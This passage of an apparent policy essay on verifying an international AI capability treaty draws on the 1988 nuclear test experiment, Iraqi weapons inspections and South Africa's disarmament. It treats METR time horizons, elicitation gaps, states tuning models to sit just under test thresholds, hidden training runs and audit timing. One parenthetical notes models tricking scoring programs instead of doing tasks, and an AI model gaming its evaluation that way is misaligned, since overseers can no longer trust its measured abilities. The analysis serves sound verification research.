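In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. Both explosions had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons.

The American on-site method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable and shortened the length that still worked. Instruments recorded how quickly the working length shrank, and scientists calculated the yield from the speed of the shock wave. Because the method did not rely on distant stations, it provided a check on the seismic curve.

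In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic data alone, very close to the on-site measurements. They used curves derived earlier, so they could not have adjusted them to fit those measurements. They concluded that the comparison supported earlier findings about the size of Soviet tests and compliance with the treaty.

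Their uncertainty was a factor of 1.28 at the 68 per cent level, or about 1.6 at 95 per cent. The 95 per cent range runs from about 70 to 183 kilotons, so even this reading alone could not have ruled out a yield above 150. One explosion also could not prove that every earlier test had been within the limit. It was mainly useful for checking the curve, and a correct curve improves the estimate for every test at the same site.

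The US Senate unanimously consented to ratification of the treaty on 25 September 1990, ending a debate that van der Vink and Paine say lasted nearly a decade. A new protocol allowed on-site yield measurements for tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. By the time the treaty entered into force that December, the Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test.

### Error bars on AI ability

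To use a band, A and B need to express their ceiling as a number. One candidate is the *time horizon* used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Suppose A and B replace task X with a ceiling of 8 hours on tasks like these.

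In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher who explained the figure could not say whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is two and a half times as high, but both intervals include the 8-hour ceiling, so A could not confidently call Opus 4.5 compliant and B could not confidently call Opus 4.6 a violation.

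The central estimates are 2.3 to 2.6 times the lower ends of these intervals. If the same proportions held for higher readings, a model would have to score between 18 and 21 hours before its whole interval was above 8. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, so the action level would be too high to measure reliably.

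Longer tasks extend the scale. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models reach up to 27 hours. But long tasks are expensive to build, and METR has to pay skilled people to attempt them. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the choice of tasks alone often added uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction.

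The published intervals leave out some sources of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Two laboratories could therefore report quite different numbers for the same model without either making a mistake.

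A fixed multiple may also represent a larger gain in capability at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A band that extends to twice the limit could therefore be generous for some limits and strict for others.

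Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. A and B could therefore define the ceiling relative to a reference model that both have. Before the treaty takes effect, they could test that model separately and compare results, much as the 1988 experiment checked the seismic curve. This would reveal differences in how they choose and score tasks, but not how well they can elicit the abilities of M, which may need quite different prompts and tools.

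### Why weak elicitation makes a symmetric band misleading

Errors from weak elicitation all go in one direction, because a bad prompt or a missing tool can hide an ability but cannot create one. (A score can be too high for other reasons. Models sometimes trick the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for this.)

The Soviet Union could in theory have lowered its readings too, by setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity that muffled the shock, but a test above 150 kilotons would have needed an impractically large cavity. Lowering M's score is much easier, and A may do it without meaning to.

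METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks, to choose suitable tools and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, but A could spend a year learning how to get better performance from M.

Suppose the scoring error is a factor of two, which is optimistic given METR's recent intervals. With the ceiling at 8 hours, limiting false alarms to 5 per cent requires an action level of about 14.3 hours. If M's true time horizon is 16 hours and elicitation is perfect, B will catch it 62 per cent of the time, as with the 300-kiloton test. If weak elicitation halves M's score, M will look the same as a model exactly at the limit, despite having twice the permitted ability, and B will catch it only 5 per cent of the time.

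B could correct for this by doubling every score if it knew that elicitation always lost half. But the loss varies between models, and B cannot measure it directly, just as it could not measure the miss rate.

The treaty should therefore demand a wider margin to clear a model than to flag it. B could flag a model above 14.3 hours but clear it only below about 2.2 hours. B would then mistakenly clear a model exactly at the ceiling only 5 per cent of the time, even if elicitation had halved its score. Readings in between would lead to more elicitation, and if the result was still in between, the default presumption would apply.

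This is hard on an honest state. If M's true time horizon is 4 hours, half of what the treaty allows, and the testers elicit all of it, M has only about a 5 per cent chance of being cleared. A's declaration of its own tests and elicitation methods could help narrow the gap. If B's team later elicited far more capability from M with ordinary methods, A would have to explain why, which at least gives A a reason to try hard to elicit it first. However, A's reported score is only as trustworthy as its account of how it tested M.

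### How quickly a finding goes out of date

A nuclear explosion has one yield forever, so seismologists in 1988 could go back to a test from 1978 with a better curve. A finding about AI ability describes something that changes. Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A developer that keeps pace with the frontier therefore improves in six months by a factor of

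2^(6 / 3.6) ≈ 3.2.

In three months it improves by a factor of about 1.8, enough to go from the 8-hour limit to the 14.3-hour action level. A state exactly at the limit at one quarterly inspection could be at the action level by the next.

METR's trend follows the best available models, so it does not mean that M itself doubles in ability every 3.6 months. But further training or better tools can still make a test of M out of date, and a model's abilities can change a lot even before its release. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from February or March 2026, rather than the one launched on 7 April. The UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its cybersecurity tests.

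The drafters can give each finding an expiry date. If B's upper estimate of A's best model is U and the ceiling is C, a developer keeping pace with the frontier will reach the ceiling in

3.6 × log₂(C / U) months.

Taken at face value, a model's score of 2 hours supports a finding that lasts 7.2 months under an 8-hour ceiling. But B should allow for a scoring error of a factor of 1.8 and for the possibility that elicitation may have brought out only half of the model's ability, which together put U at about 7.2 hours. The finding then expires after about two and a half weeks, little longer than METR needs to run the test.

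The doubling time is better known than the ability of any one model. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis it changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, although the available data were not enough to test for one possible bias, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks. But a well-measured trend can change after the treaty is signed. In January METR still described the long-run doubling time as six to seven months. Drafters who relied on that figure would have expected abilities to roughly double in six months, not triple. Recalculating the expiry date every quarter would be safer than writing it into the treaty.

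### Building up to the edge of the band

One objection is that states will treat the action level as the real limit. If B never responds below 268 kilotons, A may see no reason to stop at 150.

For nuclear tests there is a fairly good reply. The action level applies to the reading, and A controls only the yield. A test at 268 kilotons will produce a reading above the action level half the time. Even at 200 kilotons, ten tests have about a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one reading above it. Ten tests at 150 kilotons have about a 40 per cent chance, so a single high reading should not be enough for a finding of violation. The Soviet record is also mildly reassuring, although the treaty had no published action level for the Soviet Union to build up to.

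The reply is weaker for AI. Before setting off a bomb, the Soviet Union could not find out what American analysts would conclude, whereas A can run B's tests on M in private and keep adjusting M until it scores just under 14.3 hours. B can make this harder by keeping some of its tasks secret. It could also keep the action level secret, but then a state accused of exceeding that level could not check whether B had applied the same rule to everyone.

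A better remedy is to attach mild consequences to readings inside the band. A reading between 8 and 14.3 hours could bring an extra inspection, a shorter expiry date and a duty to explain, none of which requires a finding of violation. Similarly, under the 1970s understanding, a slight breach was not a violation but could still lead to consultations. An honest state would sometimes face an extra inspection, while a state that stayed in the band on purpose would face one every time.

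Military planners who learn that M's time horizon is between 2 and 20 hours may ignore the band and prepare for 20. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), an essay on what AI can learn from nuclear verification, argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. A band can support that only if B can accept a time horizon at the top of it.

### Limits with no harmless margin

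A 160-kiloton test is not much more useful to a weapons programme than a 150-kiloton test, so both countries could overlook a few small breaches with little risk. Some AI abilities may not work like this. A model that can complete all but one step of an intrusion may be nearly harmless by itself, while one that can also complete the last step may be able to shut down a power grid. If the treaty allows readings slightly above that point, it permits the capability it was supposed to prevent.

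The standard reply is to set the legal limit far enough below the dangerous level that the whole band of uncertainty is below it too. Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of 16 hours, the scoring error is a factor of two and elicitation may miss half of a model's ability. If B wants to catch a 16-hour model 95 per cent of the time, the action level can be no higher than about 4.5 hours. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent for a fully elicited model at the legal limit, that limit must then be about 2.5 hours. If inspections are three months apart and developers keep pace with the frontier, the limit falls to about 1.4 hours.

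METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. A ceiling of 1.4 hours would prohibit a model that has been on public sale for more than a year, to prevent one about seven times as capable. Better elicitation and more frequent tests would allow a higher ceiling. Without them, a state could tolerate the band only if it were willing to give up many useful models or accept a substantial chance that a dangerous one would pass.

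## False accusation and permanent suspicion: Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, a year after Iraq had invaded, the UN Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had to prove that it had done so, with no margin for uncertainty, and economic sanctions would continue until the council was satisfied. By the mid-1990s Iraq had no militarily significant stocks left, but it could not prove this, and for years it made little serious effort to. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

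### What the resolutions required

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 km and its nuclear-weapon materials. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would do the same for the nuclear programme. The council expected this to be quick. The Secretary-General had 45 days to draw up a plan, and Iraq was to hand over its chemical and biological weapons within 45 days of the council approving the plan.

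The rule for ending sanctions put the burden of proof on Iraq. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would lapse only when the council agreed that Iraq had "completed all actions" required of it. If the evidence was insufficient, the ban stayed. Any of the five permanent members could veto such an agreement, so Iraq had to convince the most sceptical of them. The resolution set no standard of proof and no deadline for settling open questions.

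By December 1999 the inspectors had been out of Iraq for a year, and the council made a milder offer. Resolution 1284 passed by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). It created a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC. If UNMOVIC and the IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days, the council would suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time.

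This shifted attention from Iraq's weapons to its conduct, which is easier to observe. But the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* (1999) noted that the council had not defined "cooperated in all respects" or the "key remaining disarmament tasks". The resolution's text, as published by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, gave the inspectors up to 60 days after starting work in Iraq to list those tasks. Iraq therefore had to let the inspectors in before it knew what tasks they would set, and it refused to do so for nearly three years.

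In November 2002 the council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which was much harsher. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) gives the full text. Under the resolution, Iraq was already in breach and had a "final opportunity" to comply. It had to produce a complete declaration within 30 days, open every site immediately and allow private interviews. False statements or omissions in the declaration, combined with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a further breach.

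A state with poor records will leave gaps in its declaration even if it has no weapons. The United States and Britain later drafted a resolution, which CBS News printed, accusing Iraq of "false statements and omissions", but they never put it to a vote.

### How declaring turned into searching

The fullest account of Iraq's side comes from *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), by the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, read captured documents and questioned senior officials in custody. The group found that Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, covered only part of its chemical and missile programmes and left out its biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

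The inspectors were more thorough than Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had expected. In July 1991 he ordered the secret destruction of large numbers of undeclared weapons, and Iraq failed to document it. The destruction brought Iraq closer to compliance but also removed the best evidence that it had complied. Amir al-Saadi, one of Saddam's advisers, later said the decision had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

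Iraq then admitted the truth in stages. In July 1995 it acknowledged producing biological agent in bulk but denied putting any in weapons. A month later Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq had to withdraw that declaration and admit to more. Iraqi officials led inspectors to boxes of documents at Kamel's chicken farm, apparently so that he would be blamed for hiding them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look old.

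In July 1998 an inspector at air force headquarters found a document on the chemical bombs Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it from her. A court imprisoned the brigadier who had failed to hide it, and Saddam set up a committee to purge such records from military factories. Iraq no longer had the weapons these records described, but it had kept no records when it destroyed weapons in 1991.

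In *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, Hans Blix (2003), the Swedish diplomat who had headed UNMOVIC since 2000, told the council that "declare and verify" had too often become "hide and seek". Inspectors had to use interviews, foreign suppliers and intelligence agencies to reconstruct a list they should have been checking.

### Blix's report of 27 January 2003

By then UNMOVIC had carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites in two months. Iraq had opened every site, with only one delay, and the inspectors had found a few empty chemical warheads. Blix credited Iraq for the access but said it was not enough, because Iraq also had to hand over any banned items or provide evidence that none remained.

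The largest gap was in the bomb count. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but the air force document it finally supplied recorded 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Without evidence to the contrary, Blix said, the inspectors had to treat these quantities as "unaccounted for".

That phrase describes a gap in the records, which could be due to an undeclared stock or to bad bookkeeping during a long war. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) warned members not to "jump to the conclusion" that the agent existed, although he could not rule it out.

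Iraq also said it had produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in the summer of 1991. Blix reported little evidence for the amount produced, no convincing evidence of its destruction, and strong signs that Iraq had made more than it declared and kept some. Iraq's declaration also left out about 650 kg of imported growth medium, enough for perhaps 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Iraq had listed this import in an earlier document, but the resubmitted version was missing the table that showed it, and the pages had been renumbered.

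Iraqi officials argued that Iraq should be presumed innocent if there was no evidence against it. Blix replied that UNMOVIC was presuming neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none. "Presumptions do not solve the problem," he told the council. "Evidence and full transparency may help."

Earlier that month, Blix (2003) had explained in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* that a court may acquit a person accused of having illegal weapons if evidence is lacking, but a state that has used such weapons needs solid evidence to convince others they are gone. Inspectors could not close a file just because Iraq "cannot prove the negative".

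This was a fair description of the evidence. But under the council's rules, sanctions would continue if the evidence stayed inconclusive, so a finding of "not assured" had much the same effect as a finding of guilt. Blix could decline to make a presumption only because Resolution 687 had already established one against Iraq.

More clean inspections could not easily change this. Suppose one government was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had hidden weapons and thought inspectors would miss them half the time. Finding nothing would lower its estimate only to 82 per cent, by the formula used earlier for tests of model M. With the same view of the inspectors, a government that started at 50 per cent would lower its estimate to 33 per cent. The two could agree about the inspections and still vote differently because they started with different estimates.

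No inspection can clear a country if governments treat an empty site as a sign that the country cleaned it, since finding weapons would also count against the country. US Secretary of State Colin Powell had suggested a similar reading of Iraqi activity to the council on 5 February, citing satellite images of trucks at a munitions depot. Blix answered that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could have been routine.

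The dispute over Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile went very differently. Iraq had tested the missile to 183 km, over the 150 km limit, but promised that the final version would stay within it. In February 2003, missile experts from several countries studied Iraq's data for two days and unanimously concluded that the missile could exceed the limit. Iraq began destroying its stock on 1 March.

The missile restriction was a limit on ability, and the inspectors settled the question within weeks because they had the missile and could calculate its range. The anthrax question remained unresolved for years because they had nothing to measure. B can examine M, like the missile, although M's abilities are much harder to calculate than a missile's range. The possible hidden model N is more like the anthrax, because B has nothing to examine.

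### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably not made any since. Iraq had also ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Searchers found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions, far fewer than 6,500 bombs.

The biological file is the most instructive because the group still could not resolve it. Iraq had declared 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agent. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed all the warheads and at least 132 of the bombs. Fragments of the remaining bombs, up to 25, might still be undiscovered. The group thought Iraq had probably destroyed its bulk agent too, but lacked the evidence to document this fully.

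These investigators worked in an occupied country with the former government's officials in custody. If they could not prove that all the agent was gone, Iraq could hardly have proved it in 2003. (Some officials had reason to lie to them, and looters had reached some sites first, so even this was not perfect access.)

Iraq was not an innocent state, however. It had built missiles that exceeded the limit, illegally imported engines for them and, until the war began, given the UN information about its biological programme that it knew to be untrue. Officials close to Saddam expected him to restart weapons programmes once sanctions ended. But the central charge, that Iraq still had stocks of banned weapons, was false or very nearly so. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, so the harm from a false accusation, F, was enormous.

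### Doubt as a deterrent

Saddam may have delayed full cooperation, even though Iraq had so little to hide, because he wanted his enemies to remain unsure about its weapons. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he regarded Iran as Iraq's main enemy and believed that the UN's failure to reach a conclusion made Iran hesitate. He worried that thorough inspections would expose Iraq's weakness.

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström analysed this kind of behaviour in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). In their model, a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction can keep a big power guessing by refusing inspections. The doubt partly substitutes for the weapons, so an unarmed state that can hide its weakness has less reason to arm. Forcing it to reveal the truth could therefore make it more likely to arm.

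The numbers get awkward when a state has two audiences. Suppose a third state, C, would gain 10 units by attacking an unarmed A but lose 40 by attacking an armed one. C attacks only if it thinks the probability that A is armed is below

10 / (10 + 40) = 20 per cent.

If A is unarmed, it therefore wants C's estimate to stay above 20 per cent. But B acts against A if B's estimate is above a threshold set by the harm that errors would cause. If that threshold is 50 per cent, A is safe from B and C as long as both estimates are between 20 and 50 per cent. If the threshold is 2 per cent, A cannot be safe from both when they share the same estimate.

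A could try to reassure B in private, but C would learn a lot just from seeing B lift its sanctions. A state in this position can escape suspicion only by exposing itself to attack. Placing the burden of proof on that state does not remove the danger, but a security guarantee against C might.

This explanation has weaknesses in Iraq's case, though. A close associate of Saddam told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. Iraq also kept telling the UN that it had no banned weapons, which seems inconsistent with bluffing. In December 2002 Saddam surprised his generals by telling them the same thing, and he ordered them to cooperate completely with the inspectors.

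### Protecting Saddam's guards

In *Saddam versus the Inspectors* (2018), the political scientist Gregory Koblentz argued that much of Iraq's obstruction was meant to protect Saddam personally. The organisations that guarded him had also hidden weapons and documents in the early 1990s, so inspectors who wanted to know how Iraq had concealed its weapons had to investigate those organisations.

Much of what the Iraq Survey Group learned fits this. One former official said Saddam was convinced that inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers. The same official said Saddam kept them out of a Ba'ath party headquarters in late 1998 for that reason, not because it contained anything banned. Before inspections, his security service told its staff to hide papers about his family, prisoners and human rights abuses. His fear of spying had some basis. In January 1999 the *Washington Post*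 and the *Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on his security apparatus.

If Koblentz is right, Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was weaker evidence of weapons than it seemed. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has banned weapons, and that 90 per cent of guilty states would obstruct inspectors. If only 10 per cent of innocent states would obstruct them, obstruction raises B's estimate to 79 per cent. If 60 per cent of innocent states would obstruct them because their rulers fear assassination, the estimate rises only to 39 per cent.

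A bluffing state and a frightened ruler may behave the same way but need different remedies. Better protection for secrets could help the ruler cooperate. For instance, inspectors could let the host cover papers unrelated to the treaty or choose another way to answer their question. A bluffing state would still refuse, because it wants others to remain unsure about what it has. Baker and colleagues suggest making refusal itself a procedural violation, which would cover both cases.

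Iraqi officials also came to believe that cooperation was pointless. Saddam used to ask his ministers whether they wanted "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In 1998 an American laboratory found traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of missile warheads, while French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. Al-Saadi told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq lost faith in the inspectors after these results.

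### Separating the causes

The burden of proof alone did not cause the war. Questions about Iraq's weapons stayed unresolved mainly because records were missing. In February 2003 Iraq gave the inspectors the names of 83 people who had helped destroy chemical weapons in 1991. It also proposed technical methods for measuring the anthrax and VX ingredients it said it had destroyed. Blix welcomed the list, but his experts doubted that anyone could measure material poured into the ground so many years earlier. A few witnesses and a proper log in 1991 could have settled much of this with little effort.

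Iraq's past deception, the cause most fully under its control, made the gaps look sinister. A state with an honest record might have persuaded people with 83 witnesses and a plausible story, but Iraq had told plausible lies before. In terms of the earlier formula, those lies raised the prior probability of guilt and lowered the value of its officials' statements as evidence.

Iraq's obstruction did great damage in the 1990s. By early 2003 it was opening its sites promptly, but questions about its weapons remained unresolved. Some obstruction continued, mainly over private interviews. Ending it probably would not have settled the questions about the bomb count or the anthrax, because inspectors still needed evidence of what had happened in the 1980s and 1991.

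Some governments were also inclined towards war before the last inspections began. In 1998 the US Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, making it US policy to support efforts to remove Saddam. According to leaked minutes of a British government meeting in July 2002, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, reported that Washington now saw military action as inevitable. France and Russia wanted more inspections after seeing the same inspection results.

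The missing records and past deception were probably enough to keep sanctions in place, but they do not by themselves explain the invasion. A better rule on proof might have taken away the main public argument for war, but it could not have constrained a government that had already decided to invade.

### How South Africa cleared itself

Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen to eliminate its nuclear weapons and welcomed inspectors to build confidence that it had done so. South Africa had secretly built six bombs. It dismantled them, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme only in March 1993.

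South Africa began with some of the same problems as Iraq. No foreign witness had watched it dismantle its bombs, and it had destroyed many of the design documents. But it still had the weapons-grade uranium and the operating records of the plant that had enriched it. IAEA inspectors calculated how much the plant might have produced and concluded that this was consistent with what South Africa had declared. South Africa also let them visit any site they asked to and talk to people who had worked on the programme. According to Blix, winning the world's confidence took two years of wholehearted cooperation.

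South Africa was also an easier case politically. It no longer faced the threats that had led it to build the bombs, it wanted to rejoin the international community, and no powerful state was looking for a reason to invade. Its example shows that a state can clear itself after destroying weapons in secret if the essential material and production records survive, but this is much harder for a state that has poured its material into the ground.

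### What would be left of a deleted model

A state that gave up a forbidden AI model would be in Iraq's position rather than South Africa's. Suppose state A trained a model with a forbidden capability and deleted it before the treaty took effect. State B later learns that the model existed and asks for proof that it is gone.

If N has a trillion 16-bit weights, it takes up about 2 terabytes and fits on a single drive. At one gigabyte a second, someone could copy it in about half an hour without changing the original. The Iraq Survey Group thought any biological bombs still missing in 2004 would probably contain only degraded agent. A copy of N, however, would still work after ten years, so B could not wait for the danger to pass.

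A can prove that it has wiped a particular drive, using a technique called *proof of secure erasure*. B sends enough random data to fill the drive. B then sends a new random number and asks for a short code that A can compute only if it has that number and all the data. If the weights still took up a tenth of the drive, A could not have stored everything B sent and would almost certainly get the code wrong. However, A could still have a copy of the weights on another drive.

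Encryption could in principle solve the problem of copies. Suppose N had existed in readable form only inside a few secure chips, and every stored copy had been encrypted with a key that never left them. Inspectors could then watch A destroy the key, which would make all the copies useless, including any that B did not know about. But A would have to show that no readable copy had left the chips since training began, and it could not create evidence of that afterwards.

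### Records to keep from the start

Blix listed the kinds of evidence that could have helped Iraq, and most have a close equivalent in AI.

| Evidence Blix wanted from Iraq | Equivalent for an AI state | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Production records | A log of every large training run and the chips it used | How much computing power was left for hidden models |
| Transport notes | A register of each copy of the weights and each large transfer out of a data centre | Where copies could have gone |
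| Destruction records | A signed record of each deletion, with an inspector present | That the listed copies are gone |
| Budgets and letters of credit | Chip purchases and electricity bills | Whether the declared data centres are the only ones |
| Interviews without intimidation | Private interviews with everyone who had access to the weights | Whether anyone knows of a secret copy |

A may not want B to read these logs in peacetime. It could give B a *hash* of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. If a dispute arose, A would produce the log, and B could check that it still matched the hash. This would expose changes of the kind Iraq made when it removed a table and renumbered the pages. A match would not show that the log was true when A wrote it, so inspectors would still need to compare the log with power meter readings and chip sellers' accounts.

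The parties should also agree in advance how large a gap is normal. The missing bombs were a third of the number Iraq said it had used. If a state with a million chips could not account for a third of their time, it could have performed about 4 × 10^27 hidden operations in a year, eleven times as many as with the 3 per cent gap considered earlier. Inspectors could not ignore a gap that large. But an honest state's logs will have small gaps too, and if the treaty does not allow for them, the state could remain under suspicion because a few hard drives failed.

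A letter annexed to Resolution 1441 barred Iraq from destroying banned items or records unless inspectors had asked for it and were present. This rule would have been far more useful in the summer of 1991. An AI treaty would need a similar rule on deletion from its first day, because developers often delete intermediate versions of a model to save space. If A feared that someone would steal a dangerous model before the inspectors arrived, it could encrypt the weights and lock the key in a jointly sealed safe until they came.

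Like the chip count, these records would do little to show that M is unable to do X.

A state may also withhold a record that would clear it of one charge because the record would expose it to another. The Iraq Survey Group was told that Iraq withheld the air force document partly because it feared Iran would sue over Iraq's use of chemical weapons. A's training logs could reveal stolen data or a spying operation. The treaty could allow such records to be used only to decide whether A has kept to the ceiling, and have private experts read them on behalf of both states. Otherwise A might withhold the records and remain under suspicion of having N rather than reveal another offence.

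## Undetected breakout

Iraq spent the 1990s unable to prove that it had no banned weapons. In the 1980s, however, it had built up a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre and reported nothing wrong. Under an AI treaty, B might likewise learn that A has a forbidden model only when it is too late to do anything about it.

### Breakout time

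*Breakout time* is how long a state needs to get from the first step of a violation to the point where others can no longer stop it or undo the result. B's checks give useful warning only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

Nuclear inspectors plan around a similar condition. Panda and McKeon explain that the core purpose of IAEA verification is to detect in time if a state diverts enough nuclear material for a weapon. The agency therefore estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into bomb parts. Its estimates are seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, which a state would first have to enrich further.

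The time to detect runs until B has enough evidence to act, so it depends on the standard of proof. Suppose B starts with a 5 per cent probability that A is cheating, and each month brings one independent clue that is three times as likely if A is cheating as if A is honest. B's estimate passes 17 per cent after two months, 50 per cent after three and 95 per cent after six. If the breakout takes five months and the response takes one, B will be too late if it waits for 95 per cent. A presumption of capability shortens the wait, because A has to produce its evidence before B has built a case.

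### A hidden training run

For an AI example, suppose A hides 30,000 chips, the 3 per cent gap considered earlier, and uses them to train N from scratch. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and N needs 10^26 operations to be able to do X. Training then takes

10^26 / (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 × 10^6 seconds, or about 96 days.

Breakout time ends when training finishes, because A can then copy the weights to a drive in about half an hour and keep them somewhere B doesn't know about.

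Suppose also that B audits A's chips every 90 days, needs 20 days to confirm that something is wrong, and then needs 45 more to get the hidden chips switched off. If A starts just after an audit, B notices the gap on day 90, confirms it on day 110 and stops the chips on day 155, about two months after N is finished. With an audit every 30 days, B stops them on day 95, a day before N would be finished.

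That assumes the audit never misses the gap. If each audit has an independent 60 per cent chance of detecting it, the three audits on days 30, 60 and 90 together have a 94 per cent chance of catching A. But only the day 30 audit leaves enough time to respond, so the chance of catching A in time is 60 per cent. Reporting only the overall detection rate would therefore make the treaty look much safer than it is.

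A could break out faster by secretly training a copy of M further instead. If this takes 1 per cent of the 5 × 10^26 operations assumed for M's original training, the same hidden chips finish in less than five days, and no plausible audit schedule leaves 65 days for confirmation and response. B would have to limit the hidden chips to about 1,500, or 0.15 per cent of A's million, to make this breakout take 96 days. Compute accounting therefore affects how much time B has as well as how large a hidden model can be.

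Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that finding a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". B could still use the information to repair its networks, prepare for an attack or impose sanctions that discourage the next violation. But it could no longer prevent A from having the model, so Daley wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run.

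### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material. In practice, the inspectors checked the material Iraq declared, which was mostly fuel for its research reactors, and the accounts for that fuel balanced.

In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor before it could start operating. Over the following decade Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, mainly with large electromagnets that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Other countries had largely abandoned this method after the Second World War, so few people were looking for it. Some of the work took place at the research centre that IAEA inspectors visited, in buildings they did not enter, and some at sites Iraq had never declared. Baute (2004) concedes in *Timeline Iraq*, a retrospective in the IAEA's own bulletin, that traditional safeguards had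 enough loopholes for the programme to go undetected for a decade.

According to an IAEA account of the first inspections after the Gulf War, the press had speculated for years about secret nuclear work in Iraq, but there was no hard information. National sources held what little information existed, and inspectors received an edited version only after the war. A state may have good reasons to protect its intelligence sources on a rival, but an international verifier cannot follow up clues that the state does not share.

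The declared fuel was also a risk. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and build one bomb within months. Inspectors checked the fuel only about twice a year, so Iraq could have removed the uranium well before their next visit. The bombing campaign of January 1991 interrupted the work.

In findings published by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA reported that Iraq had made major progress towards a weapon but still faced significant hurdles to completing one. So the breakout failed, although the inspection system deserves little credit for that. Iraq kept hiding the programme after losing the war. Its staff buried enrichment equipment, dug it up and moved it between sites in convoys. When inspectors found the equipment at a military camp, guards refused them entry at the front while a convoy left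 by the back, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The inspectors photographed the trucks, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

An AI treaty that inspected only declared models would repeat the main mistake, because N would not be on the list.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

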